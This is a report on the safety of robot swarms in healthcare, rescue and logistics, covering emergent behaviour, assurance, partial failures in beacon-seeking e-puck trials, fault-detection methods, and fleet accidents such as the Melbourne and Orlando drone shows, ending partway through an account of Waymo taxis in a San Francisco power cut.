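# Robot swarms in healthcare, emergency rescue and logistics: safety risks and the assurance needed before deployment

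## What a robot swarm is and what is proposed in the three sectors

A robot swarm is a group of robots whose collective behaviour comes from each robot's local decisions, with no central controller. Each robot senses its surroundings, may exchange short messages with the robots nearest to it, and chooses its own next move. Swarms are modelled on insect colonies, where thousands of ants find food and build nests without any ant directing the work. Robotics researchers have studied robot swarms for over two decades, mostly in laboratories and simulations. They now propose using them for jobs where a failure could injure people or leave them without help, such as delivering drugs inside the body, finding survivors, putting out fires and moving goods.

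The usual alternative to a swarm is a directed fleet, a group of robots whose routes or tasks a central system assigns. If twenty delivery robots in a hospital work as a directed fleet, each reports its position to a server, which computes collision-free routes and orders robot 7 to wait at the lift until robot 12 has passed. If they work as a swarm, robot 7 detects robot 12 coming the other way, both apply the same give-way rule, and no machine holds a plan for the whole building. If the server fails, the directed fleet stops or at least gets no new routes. The swarm avoids this risk because it does not depend on a server, but a safety engineer cannot inspect a single plan before the robots move. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) describes the same trade-off. Central planning is efficient and verifiable but brittle when communication channels saturate or fail, while a pure swarm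 gives up the best overall plan and the formal verification that industrial certification requires.

### Emergent behaviour and the micro-macro problem

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from the robots' interactions and that nobody programmed into any single robot. Suppose engineers give each robot in that hospital the rule "stay near your neighbours" so that the group does not scatter and lose radio contact. A robot tested alone has no neighbours, so the rule has no effect and the robot passes every test. Now thirty robots come down a corridor, and the leading one pauses in a doorway to let a trolley pass. The robots behind it stop in turn, each to stay near the ones ahead. When the trolley has gone, the leader stays where it is because its neighbours are standing still. Nobody else can get through the doorway, although every robot is working properly and following its rule,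 and nobody programmed them to block it.

An engineer who wants the doorway clear has to work backwards from the wanted behaviour of the group to rules for single robots, a difficulty known as the micro-macro problem. A weaker pull towards neighbours may clear the doorway but also scatter the robots. A rule to keep out of doorways needs robots that can recognise one, and thirty robots that all avoid a doorway may queue on both sides of it.

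In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) say that existing approaches to responsible robotics are not enough for swarms, in short because of emergence. Conventional engineers treat emergent properties as bugs to fix, but swarm designers want them. The paper adds that swarms are typically stochastic, meaning that chance affects what they do. For example, the doorway might stay clear in nine trials and jam in the tenth.

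Designing a swarm gets harder as the task takes in more of the real world. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) uses three labels from the systems theorist R. L. Ackoff to describe this. Finding the rules that make robots gather in one place is a "puzzle", because the designer can treat the swarm as a closed system and isolate what matters. Building a general method that takes a task description and automatically searches for suitable control software is a "problem", with far more candidates to search and several acceptable answers. Getting a large swarm to work out of the box among people, animals and other machines, under regulations and within a budget, is a "mess", because none of these issues can be solved independently of the others. The thirty robots in the corridor are part of a mess once they have to share it with a porter pushing a trolley.

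Automatic search helps with the problem, but its results do not always transfer. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (Kegeleirs and Birattari, 2025) describes a "deployment gap", in which control software that works in simulation, or even on one physical robot, may fail on a different robot. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from small, cheap machines with noisy sensors, which seriously limits what it can prove about how swarms would perform in a hospital or a burning building.

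### Degrees of adaptation

A swarm adapts when it changes what it does in response to conditions, and it can do this in very different ways. Some robots react to their surroundings using fixed rules, such as backing two metres away from any person they meet. Other swarms keep their rules but tune or learn the parameters. After a week of jammed doorways, for example, the preferred distance between neighbours might drift from one metre to three. Robots can also acquire new behaviour written during a mission, such as "pass doors in single file", which no engineer tested beforehand.

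Garzón Ramos and Hauert leave open whether a swarm in the real world should follow fixed rules or keep learning, and they cite work in which robots generate control software on board. The usual practice is still to design controllers before a mission. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (2026) proposes to change that by putting large AI models on board the robots.

The choice determines how far engineers can rely on tests. With fixed rules, they can test the exact program that will run. With tuned parameters, they have to test a range of values and make sure the swarm stays within it. If robots write new behaviour in the field, they no longer run the program that passed the tests, so engineers have to rely on limits that no new behaviour may cross and on checks during the mission.

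### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

*Trustworthy Swarms* (Wilson, Chance, Winter and colleagues, 2023) names technical, human and societal trust as a key challenge to using swarms. How much people trust a system can differ from how trustworthy it is, meaning how far it merits their reliance. A ward team may come to rely on delivery robots that have worked for a month, although nobody has checked what they do during a fire alarm. A rescue crew may refuse a well-tested search swarm because they cannot see why it changed direction. A friendlier display could raise trust in both cases without making either swarm safer.

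Assurance is the planned activities and evidence that give justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. It includes verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the real need. If the specification for the hospital robots requires only that they stay in radio contact, the swarm that jams the doorway passes verification but fails validation, because the hospital needs doors that people can use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for thirty robots on one floor at night therefore does not cover sixty robots at visiting time.

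Evidence of this kind is thin. Kegeleirs and Birattari complain that researchers often assume the qualities people want from swarms (tolerance of faults, flexibility, and the ability to work at any size) instead of verifying them. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every state a system can reach, is hard to apply because the number of states multiplies with each added robot, a problem called state explosion. If each robot can be in ten states, thirty robots can be in 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Newer methods can handle larger groups, but some need a great deal of expert knowledge and others check only the software. Researchers therefore commonly fall back on demonstrations, for instance that performance holds at several swarm sizes. Kegeleirs and Birattari cite recent findings that scalability has practical limits even in systems designed for it.

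### What is proposed, and how far it has come

The most ambitious proposals in healthcare involve robots too small to see. Winfield and colleagues list cancer treatment with nanorobots as a possible use, in swarms that could number in the millions, and targeted drug delivery as a future application. Kegeleirs and Birattari suggest that a swarm in a hospital could gather information for other machines, so that a delivery robot could find the doctor who had requested an item.

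In logistics, a swarm would have to outperform a centrally directed fleet. Warehouse operators already route hundreds of mobile robots through a central planner, as Zhou and Hunt note. They suggest local rules could help where a blockage makes central planning too slow. Robots in the congested area would steer around one another while the planner kept directing those in the rest of the building. Researchers usually study how robots carry goods through foraging, a task in which robots move items from one place to another. In most of these experiments, according to Kegeleirs and Birattari, the robots carry no real objects, so the experiments don't test gripping, dropping or heavy loads.

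Of the three sectors, emergency rescue has had the most public testing. Proposals include drones that search for survivors after a disaster and drones that put out small fires. Kegeleirs and Birattari doubt that a swarm is the best stand-alone search-and-rescue system and would rather use it to give human rescuers maps and victims' positions. *SwarmNxt* (2026), which presents an open-source drone platform, describes fully autonomous swarm operation in such missions as an active area of research. Groups of drones in use today are generally controlled centrally over mobile networks, according to Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026), which announces work on a decentralised replacement.

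A competition in Alaska in June 2026 suggests how much work remains. According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), three finalist teams each had to watch a vast area for eight hours and detect, locate and suppress up to three small controlled fires without human intervention, with a target of ten minutes from ignition. Nobody won the grand prize, and the fleet of Anduril, an American defence company, failed to detect either of its first two test fires (Mouallem, *How to win an XPRIZE*, 2026). Anduril still took first place in the autonomous-response track. Dryad Networks' own account, *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026), reports detection in 12 minutes or less and a drone that hit the fire with suppressant. The company plans operational pilots for 2027 and sales for 2028. It is doubtful how much of this was swarming.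 In XPRIZE's description, Anduril's software pools the data from all sensors and the nearest suitable aircraft gets the task, which is how a directed fleet works.

Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm when a Royal Society journal accepted their paper in November 2024, and Kegeleirs and Birattari found none reported by June 2025. This very probably still holds for healthcare, rescue and logistics in October 2026. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, a keynote abstract from May, Sabine Hauert (2026), a professor of swarm engineering at the University of Bristol, wrote that the field "is approaching the point" where it can deliver such systems. The wording was stronger in a March conference notice advertising Hauert as a speaker, Robotics and Automation's *Out-of-the-box robot swarms for everyday applications* (2026), which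 referred to advances "powering swarm deployments".

Armies are further along. FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones* reports that the Norwegian Army has taken delivery of surveillance drones under a development contract, with swarm software from FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute. The British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with eight drones, according to Dstl, the British defence laboratory that ran the project. Reports differ on whether swarms are in use in Ukraine. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes routine missions there in which a person marks an area and a few drones decide among themselves which one strikes and when. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that swarms have not been used in Ukraine on any meaningful scale and that most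 current technology amounts to one operator with many platforms. Both accounts can be accurate, because a few drones that coordinate a strike among themselves would hardly count as a swarm in RUSI's sense.

There are no commercial swarms to observe in the three civil sectors, so operating experience and accident records have to come from directed fleets. Fleets are informative about common-cause failure, in which many robots fail at once from one shared cause, because wind or a software error copied onto every machine can bring down a group however its routes are chosen. They are much less informative about partial failure, in which a faulty robot still works in some respects and so can still influence its neighbours. A fleet robot with a bad sensor sends its bad data to the server, where an engineer can look for it, whereas a swarm robot passes the error to nearby machines, which act on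 it.

### The dispute over what counts as a swarm

In the older, canonical definition that Kegeleirs and Birattari cite, a swarm's strengths emerge from redundancy, self-organisation, and purely local sensing and communication. Hauert wants to move beyond swarms of many simple, identical robots. Her swarms would consist of specialised robots with richer perception that exchange information both locally and through "global or quasi-global communication".

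Kegeleirs and Birattari give practical reasons for loosening the definition of a swarm. They argue that researchers simplify their experiments just to keep the name "swarm", and that industry often finds the result impractical compared with a centralised system. They would accept a swarm with a leader or a central component as long as the robots still organise themselves locally. *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms* (Nandi, 2026) describes a hybrid of this sort, in which miniature boats combine onboard distributed control with light central planning, so far in controlled experiments.

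More communication also has drawbacks, including for safety. Zhou and Hunt mention a finding that robots can adapt better to change when their communication is restricted. Winfield and colleagues claim that swarms tolerate faults partly because they are completely decentralised and so have no common point of failure. A network that every robot depends on would create one.

Zhou and Hunt try to dissolve the argument by treating swarming as a mode that a group enters, so that one set of robots can be a directed fleet at noon and a swarm at five past. They want graceful degradation, a gradual and bounded loss of performance as faults accumulate. For each region of the workspace, the system compares the costs of the two modes and hands control to the robots there when

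$$E_C + \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{S} > E_D + \gamma\Phi + h.$$

Here $E_C$ is the ordinary cost of central control, and $\mathbf{S}$ lists the local stresses on it, such as an overloaded planner or a jammed radio link, with weights $\mathbf{w}$. On the other side, $E_D$ is the inefficiency of local rules, and $\gamma\Phi$ is the expected cost of reconciling the robots' separate maps and task lists when the planner takes over again. The margin $h$ keeps the system from switching back and forth between central and local control. Nobody yet knows how to set the weights so that stresses as different as a slow computer and a legal ban on a radio frequency can be compared. Zhou and Hunt list this as an open problem.

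They tested the idea in simulation with an optimal planner, a faster approximate planner and a decentralised mode. As the number of robots grew, the system dropped the optimal planner once it finished fewer than 80% of its batches of tasks in time, and dropped the approximate planner once it finished fewer than 50%. Under changing workloads, the system changed modes without switching rapidly back and forth. These results support the switching rule but very little else, because the simulation drew running times and costs from statistical distributions, and the figures for the "decentralised" mode came from benchmark runs of a simple priority planner, not from robots following local rules.

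The hard part for safety is the switch between the planner and swarm control. Zhou and Hunt write that while some robots have changed mode and others have not, the group passes through a "window of vulnerability" in which neither the planner's guarantees nor the swarm's coherence holds. If the robots have lost their link to the planner, they must also judge from local signals when it is safe to reconnect. Testing the planner and the swarm separately would not cover a case where half the robots in a hospital corridor still follow the planner and the rest already follow their neighbours.

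## Beacon-seeking robots: how partial failures limit reliability

Robot swarms are reputed to survive the loss of individual robots because many robots can do the same job. *Safety in numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2006) remarks that researchers often claim this robustness but much less often support it with theory or experiments. *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) tested the claim by disabling robots in a group of ten moving towards an infrared beacon. The group coped well with robots that failed completely but badly with partial failures, in which a robot could no longer move yet kept signalling to its neighbours.

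### How the group moves

The robots were e-pucks, small two-wheeled machines designed for teaching, with a ring of infrared sensors around the body. For these trials, each robot also carried infrared emitters that flashed 80 times a second so that its neighbours could tell it from ordinary infrared light. The sensors detect only whether the beacon's light reaches the robot, not where the beacon is, and a robot in another's shadow does not detect the beacon at all.

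Each robot follows three rules. It turns away from anything that comes too close. If 2.5 seconds pass without such a turn, it heads for the centre of the group, which it estimates from the directions of the flashing signals. A robot lit by the beacon starts turning away at a slightly greater distance than one in the shade.

The group moves because lit and shaded robots behave differently. The lit robots are at the front, with nearly all their neighbours behind them, so turning away from those neighbours early moves them towards the beacon. The shaded robots let others get closer before turning away, and they close up from behind. A group of ten robots moves forward at about 12 centimetres a minute. This is emergent behaviour in the strict sense, since one robot running the same program cannot find the beacon. Bjerknes and Winfield found that at least five robots are needed.

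### Why a half-dead robot does more harm than a dead one

Before testing faults on real robots, engineers can use a failure mode and effect analysis, which lists the ways each part might fail and traces what each failure would do to the whole system. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini summarise one in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* for a related swarm, in which robots stay together by radio and surround an object such as a chemical hazard. They considered the effect of six faults, from failed motors to a total breakdown, on each of five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group and nine had minor effects. In the other six, a robot with failed motors or a failed control system could hold back the group.

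These counts don't show how often each fault occurs. Bjerknes and Winfield consider the motor drive the part most likely to be the least reliable, so the serious combinations may also be common. The analysis also treats a collision with an obstacle as minor, but in a hospital corridor the obstacle could be a patient.

In the beacon experiment, a robot that fails completely stops flashing, and its neighbours steer around it as an obstacle and move on. A robot with failed motors but working emitters keeps flashing, so its neighbours still count it when they estimate the centre of the group. As the others advance, its signal shifts their estimates backwards, and they turn back towards it. The group escapes only when its drift towards the beacon outweighs this pull, and sometimes a healthy robot stays behind, circling the broken one.

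Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the group took to get clear of failed robots, with ten runs for each case. They call this the "self-repair time", although the group leaves the failed robots unrepaired. The baseline is the time the group would take to leave a failed robot behind if the failure didn't slow the group down.

| Failure in a group of ten | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
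|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowdown | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 s | not given; the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One completely failed robot delayed the group by about a minute, which could be chance because it is well within the spread between runs. One partially failed robot delayed it by about nine minutes, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only ten runs. The average self-repair time with two partially failed robots understates the harm because it excludes runs in which the group never got free. In the six successful runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind.

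### The number of robots that must work

Reliability engineers have a standard model for systems that need at least $k$ of their $n$ parts. If each robot works throughout the mission with probability $R$, the probability that at least $k$ of them do is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} R^i (1-R)^{n-i}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{i}$ counts the ways to choose which $i$ robots work. If each of ten robots works with probability 0.9 and the task needs five, as the beacon task does, the formula gives a success probability of about 0.9999, or roughly one failed mission in 7,000. Swarms' reputation for reliability rests on this calculation, which holds as long as the failed robots do not interfere with the working ones.

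Suppose any partial failure stalls the group. All $n$ robots must then avoid partial failure, and if each does so with probability $R$, the group's reliability is $R^n$. Even at $R = 0.99$, this is about 0.90 for ten robots and 0.37 for a hundred. Adding spare robots therefore makes a stall more likely, because each spare could also partially fail.

Both calculations assume that robots fail independently. If a single software error disabled all ten robots in one mission out of ten, each robot would still work with probability 0.9, but the group's reliability would also be 0.9 instead of 0.9999.

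Winfield, Harper and Nembrini put both kinds of failure into one formula. If $p_1$ is the probability that a robot's motors fail while it keeps signalling, and $p_6$ the probability that it dies completely, a group of $N$ robots has reliability

$$R_{\text{group}} = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N.$$

The first term is the probability that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second subtracts the probability that every robot has failed completely. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_6 = 0.1$, reliability peaks at about 0.996 with three or four robots and falls to about 0.90 with a hundred. Complete failures are a hundred times as likely as partial ones in this example, but partial failures become the main cause of unreliability once the group is large enough for redundancy to compensate for complete ones. The formula is optimistic in assuming that a single working robot can finish the job. The beacon swarm needs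 five robots to move at all, which is already more than the three or four at which the formula gives the highest reliability.

### Why adding robots can make it worse

Bjerknes and Winfield then modelled how reliability changes with time and swarm size. They assumed a mean time between failures of eight hours per robot, a figure from an earlier study that followed 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. Their own e-pucks may have failed more often because of a weak battery connector. With the eight-hour figure, the probability that a robot is still working after $t$ minutes is $e^{-t/480}$. For ten robots and $k = 5$, the group's reliability is above 0.99 after 100 minutes but drops to about 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300.

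That calculation ignores anchoring. To include it, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated how long a group of any size needs to get clear of a half-dead robot. In their swarm, speed falls with the square root of the number of robots, $v = C/\sqrt{N}$, and the group's diameter grows with it, $d = D\sqrt{N}$. A robot can fail anywhere in the group, so on average the others have to move half a diameter to leave it behind. The time this takes is

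$$t_s = \frac{d}{2v} = \frac{D}{2C}\,N.$$

It is proportional to the number of robots. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, which makes about 88 seconds per robot.

Ten robots that each fail once in eight hours produce a failure every 48 minutes on average, and the group needs less than 15 minutes to get clear. Forty robots produce a failure every 12 minutes but need almost an hour, during which nearly five fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed, from their trials with ten robots, that a group can lose at most a tenth of its members, which for forty robots is four. The probability of staying within this limit is about 0.9 for twenty robots but only about 0.5 for forty. If each robot failed once every 24 hours instead, a group of seventy could reach 0.9.

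An engineer should not apply the figure of forty robots to a different swarm. The model is pessimistic because it treats every breakdown as the most harmful kind, and it extends a limit measured on ten robots to groups of up to a hundred. Another program would give different constants, or might not hold the robots together so tightly. The comparison between the rate of failure and the rate of escape does apply to other swarms. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that any swarm will stall at some size if its robots can come to fail faster than it can get clear of them.

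They limit the $k$-out-of-$n$ model to teamwork, meaning tasks that robots can complete only by interacting. If each hospital robot carries its own parcel, one robot could finish the work alone, though slowly, and the hospital loses only one delivery if a robot is stranded. But the robots may still interact in other ways. If they follow a rule to stay near their neighbours, like the one that jammed the doorway in the earlier example, a robot with failed motors and a working radio could hold others in the corridor, just as the e-puck did.

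Winfield's view seems to have changed. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini wrote that fault tolerance in swarms "comes for free", but they also warned about partial failures and called for measures against them. Bjerknes and Winfield later concluded that large swarms need an active defence, something like an immune system, and that this need arises with fewer than a hundred robots.

### Finding the faulty robot

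An active defence has to detect the failed robot and then respond to it. Many existing detection methods are poorly suited to motor failure, the fault that did the damage in the beacon trials. A common method is the time-out, which treats a robot as failed if it doesn't answer a message within a set time. Another makes the robots flash in step, like fireflies, so that a robot that stops flashing is easy to spot. Both would miss an e-puck with dead motors and working electronics, because it would keep answering and flashing.

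A faulty robot's neighbours could notice, however, that it isn't moving. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) develops an approach in which robots look for faults in one another by comparing each neighbour's behaviour with an internal model of how a healthy robot should behave. A good model is difficult to supply when the surroundings and the task keep changing. Alternatively, the robots can be compared with each other and any outlier treated as suspect, so that the standard for normal behaviour comes from the swarm itself and changes with the task.

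O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, builds such a comparison on the immune system, which has to attack infections while tolerating the body's own cells. To watch its motors, each robot stores five-second snippets of its speed, turning rate and power use, and gives every snippet a score $x$ that changes according to

$$\dot{x} = m_{\text{self}}\,(1 + k_1 m_{\text{known}}) - k_2 \sum_j m_j - k_3.$$

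Here $m_{\text{self}}$ measures how well the snippet matches the robot's own last fifty seconds, $m_j$ how well it matches those of neighbour $j$, and $m_{\text{known}}$ how well it matches the closest entry in a library of known faults. The constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ set the relative weights of these matches. A pattern that one robot keeps repeating and no other robot shows gets a high score, and a robot whose score exceeds a threshold counts as faulty. If all the robots slow down for the same corner, their scores stay low.

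By the same formula, the method can miss a fault that several robots share. For motor faults in a group of ten, $k_2$ is 0.3. If four of a robot's nine neighbours show a pattern as strongly as the robot itself does, the four subtract 1.2 times the match, while the robot's own behaviour adds 1 times the match. Unless the library already holds something similar, the score falls and the method treats the fault as normal. Dust that clogged every robot's wheels equally could therefore go unnoticed.

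O'Keeffe tested the method on up to 20 simulated robots that collected items while their motors and sensors wore out. Most earlier studies had introduced sudden faults in a few robots and left the rest in perfect order. In O'Keeffe's simulations, the condition of a part fell gradually from 1 (perfect) towards 0, and in some experiments all the robots were wearing out at the same time. In preliminary runs, the swarm collected the most items when robots went for maintenance once a part's condition had fallen to between 0.7 and 0.8. Robots that went earlier lost too much working time, and some that waited until 0.3 or below could no longer get back to base.

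The target was therefore 0.75, but the method detected worn motors later than that. When one robot in ten was wearing out, the median condition at detection was between 0.40 and 0.60, depending mainly on whether the method had a fault library. This is late but usually early enough for the robot to get home. The median rate of false alarms was zero, but false alarms became more frequent once six or more robots out of ten were wearing out together, particularly in the versions with a library. On average, a swarm using the method kept between 70% and 97% of its fault-free performance, and in most of the cases tested no robot broke down in the field. These are good results for a simulation. However, O'Keeffe had to choose the constants by hand after automatic tuning gave unsatisfactory results, and a hospital or fire service would have to choose them again for its own robots and kinds of dirt.

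Comparing neighbours has another weakness, which the beacon trials also illustrate. A healthy e-puck circling a broken one makes no progress either. Neighbours that vote on who is faulty may throw out both, while a robot that checks only its own hardware will not notice that a neighbour is holding it back. Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, tries to tell the source of the trouble from its victims. Each robot turns its own loss of performance into a number called internal stress, broadcasts a signal based on it, and adds up the signals that it receives from its neighbours as external stress. It then calculates

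$$r = \frac{H_{\text{int}}}{H_{\text{int}} + H_{\text{ext}} + \epsilon},$$

where $H_{\text{int}}$ and $H_{\text{ext}}$ are the two kinds of stress and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 points to a source and a ratio near 0 to a victim. A likely source goes into quarantine at a total stress above 0.30, a likely victim only above 0.45. Victims recover once they are away from the source and return to work, while the source's stress stays high and keeps it in quarantine.

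In simulations with 30 to 120 robots, Cui reports that the method reduced the harm to healthy robots and continued to work when messages were lost, even under complete communication failure. However, a robot that receives no signals has no external stress once the old stress has decayed, so its ratio goes to 1 and every impaired robot looks like a source. With no communication, the method would therefore amount to self-diagnosis. The simulation also gives each robot an exact figure for its own performance, whereas a real e-puck with a stripped gear might register that its wheels are turning and fail to detect the fault.

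Speed is one reason for preferring Cui's method. Cui cites a detection time of about 51 seconds, give or take 18, for an established method of comparing neighbours, and considers this too slow to stop faults from spreading. Whether it is too slow depends on the swarm. In the beacon trials, one partially failed robot held up the group for about a quarter of an hour, so a detector that took a minute would have been quick enough, but a minute may be too long for drones flying close together.

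A fault that comes and goes is harder still to catch, because the robot may be working normally again by the time anyone checks it. For example, a robot may briefly lose its satellite positioning signal among tall buildings. Each dropout puts a small error into the robot's reported position, and its neighbours build the error into their own. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, knew of no earlier swarm method for such faults. Their robots form a temporary hierarchy under a leader and pass position data along it. Before anything goes wrong, each robot also sets up a backup route to the leader. Routes are scored by their number of steps and congestion. The robot repeatedly asks its neighbours for their routes' scores, adds the score of the link to each neighbour, and chooses the route with the lowest total.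 It then uses a statistical test to compare the data that arrive by the main and backup routes. If they disagree too much, it uses the backup until the fault has passed.

Oğuz and colleagues report that in formations of 20 robots with moving leaders, the faults did not stop the robots from getting into formation, and the method detected faults accurately with few false alarms. But the method needs a network that stays predictable for a while, which is why the robots have a hierarchy, and under a strict definition a group with a hierarchy is not entirely a swarm. The scenario also assumes that the leader itself has no fault, so the designers would have to show how the group replaces a leader whose own position data are sometimes wrong.

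### What to do with a faulty robot

The obvious response to a partial failure is to switch the robot off, which makes the failure complete. The measured times suggest this would help the beacon swarm, which took 879 seconds to get clear of one partially failed robot but 387 seconds to get clear of one that had failed completely. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini proposed something similar, that robots identify partially failed neighbours and isolate them from the rest of the swarm. An e-puck that could detect its own motor failure would only have to stop flashing.

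A robot that has been switched off is still an obstacle. In O'Keeffe's (2025) simulations, a robot that broke down outside the base stayed in the way until the end of the run, and one of the test areas had corridors only two metres wide. O'Keeffe observes that fault tolerance in swarms has so far meant reacting to faults after they have caused failures. The alternative, which factories use for their machines, is to predict wear and service the robot while it can still drive to the workshop. O'Keeffe reports that in many scenarios, though not all, this had an advantage over shutting robots down or isolating them.

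Predictive maintenance suits a hospital or a warehouse better than a collapsed building. O'Keeffe's robots got the repairs they needed whenever they reached base, which requires a base, spare parts and somebody to fit them. Predictive maintenance also works only for faults with detectable early signs. A motor with a worn bearing draws more power for a while before the bearing seizes, but a robot can get wedged under a hospital bed without any such sign.

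### What has to hold before a swarm is robust

A swarm's robustness depends on its behaviour, its size and the faults that occur, so developers have to measure it under those specific conditions. For a task that depends on teamwork, they need to know $k$, the minimum number of robots required, which they can find by removing robots until the behaviour stops. They also need to test partial failures, not just complete ones. Switching off three robots and showing that the rest carry on tests the easiest case. Better tests include cutting a robot's motors while leaving its radio on, and feeding a robot sensor data that are wrong only some of the time.

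The tests have to include the largest group intended for use, because a result for ten robots may not hold for forty. Thirty hospital robots that each fail once in eight hours will produce a new failure every 16 minutes on average. If the swarm and the staff together take longer than that to clear each one, broken robots will pile up in the corridor. A building's operators have to specify in advance how many broken robots it can tolerate, and for how long.

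Fault detectors also need testing, because wrongly isolating healthy robots brings the group closer to $k$, just as breakdowns do. Neither spare robots nor a detector that looks for outliers will help against a common-cause failure.

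## Fleet accidents: many machines failing from one cause

Four accidents between 2021 and 2025 show how one cause can disable many machines, or trouble with a few can stop the rest. Two happened at drone light shows, one in a grocery warehouse and one in San Francisco. All four groups were directed fleets, although the drone industry and accident investigators often call light shows swarms. The show drones followed preplanned flight paths, the warehouse robots got their routes from a central control system, and the driverless taxis steered themselves but got their trips from the company that runs them.

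### Melbourne, July 2023: wind

On 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour. Within three minutes, its ground computer had lost contact with almost 400 of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

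Each drone weighed 725 grams and followed a list of timed waypoints. The drones passed within about 1.5 metres of each other and had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so they stayed apart only as long as each was in the right place at the right moment. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 at ground level. The pilot knew it was probably windier higher up and launched anyway. Under the operator's wind plan, the crew could have sent up a single drone to check, but neither pilot knew this.

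The wind reached the limit ten seconds after the launch command, and ten seconds later 85 drones were reporting errors. The pilot's screen showed the wind speed throughout, on a display added in a recent software version, but the display gave no alarm and neither pilot knew it was there. The drones left the launch area on schedule, and within 40 seconds the wind had risen to 18.5 metres per second. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower layers and collided.

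The pilot then ordered the fleet to hold position ("loiter"). The drones received the order, but even at full throttle they could not hold position against the wind, and most sank into the harbour while still in loiter mode. The operator lost 427 of the 500 drones, and divers recovered 236. The port had closed the area to boats.

The pilot had spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show away from a boat's mast. The ATSB thought this would take someone familiar with the software about five minutes. The port allowed only a 15-minute window, and the client and the operator's new chief executive were waiting. The operator now requires two approved pilots at every show, flies single drones to test the wind, and has the crew decide at several set points during the launch whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alarm. It has since opened an investigation into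 another show, at Sydney Harbour in May 2026, where it records that 89 drones were lost.

### Orlando, December 2024: wrong settings

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew 500 drones of about a kilogram each over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, in hardly any wind. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones failed to accept their launch data, so the crew rebooted the entire fleet shortly before the show. All but two drones then showed as ready, but the crew had not sent out the file with the final flight paths.

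The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. According to WDBO's local news summary, *NTSB* (2026), someone had entered a show centre about 5 metres from the correct place, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. A heading error of 7 degrees shifted the show about 18 metres towards the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. Several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided.

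The pilot lost control of 43 drones, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). One climbed to about 42 metres, fell, and hit a seven-year-old boy at about 72 kilometres an hour. He needed open-heart surgery. The geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain stray drones, was also wrong because the pilot's laptop still had a buffer of 5 metres, which the company had cut to 1 metre twelve days earlier.

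The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show centre correctly. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings. The company says it now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists and independent checks, and that it has locked flight settings and enlarged its safety zones.

### Erith, July 2021: a fire from three robots

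Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses where robots drive on top of a large grid and lift out goods stored below. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at its Erith warehouse in London and started a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The statement gives no reason for the collision. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021), published eleven days after the fire, reports that the London Fire Brigade still called the cause unclear.

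Nobody was hurt. The sprinklers worked, and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Ocado credits the limited damage partly to measures it took after a fire safety review in 2019. Still, about 800 staff had to leave the building, 100 firefighters attended, and the company cancelled or diverted thousands of orders, as The Grocer reported. The site reopened two days later.

There is no evidence that the three robots shared a fault, so the collision may not have been a common-cause failure. The shutdown was a common-cause failure, because the fire stopped all the other robots in the building even though nothing was wrong with them.

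### San Francisco, December 2025: too many calls for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes social media videos of several driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

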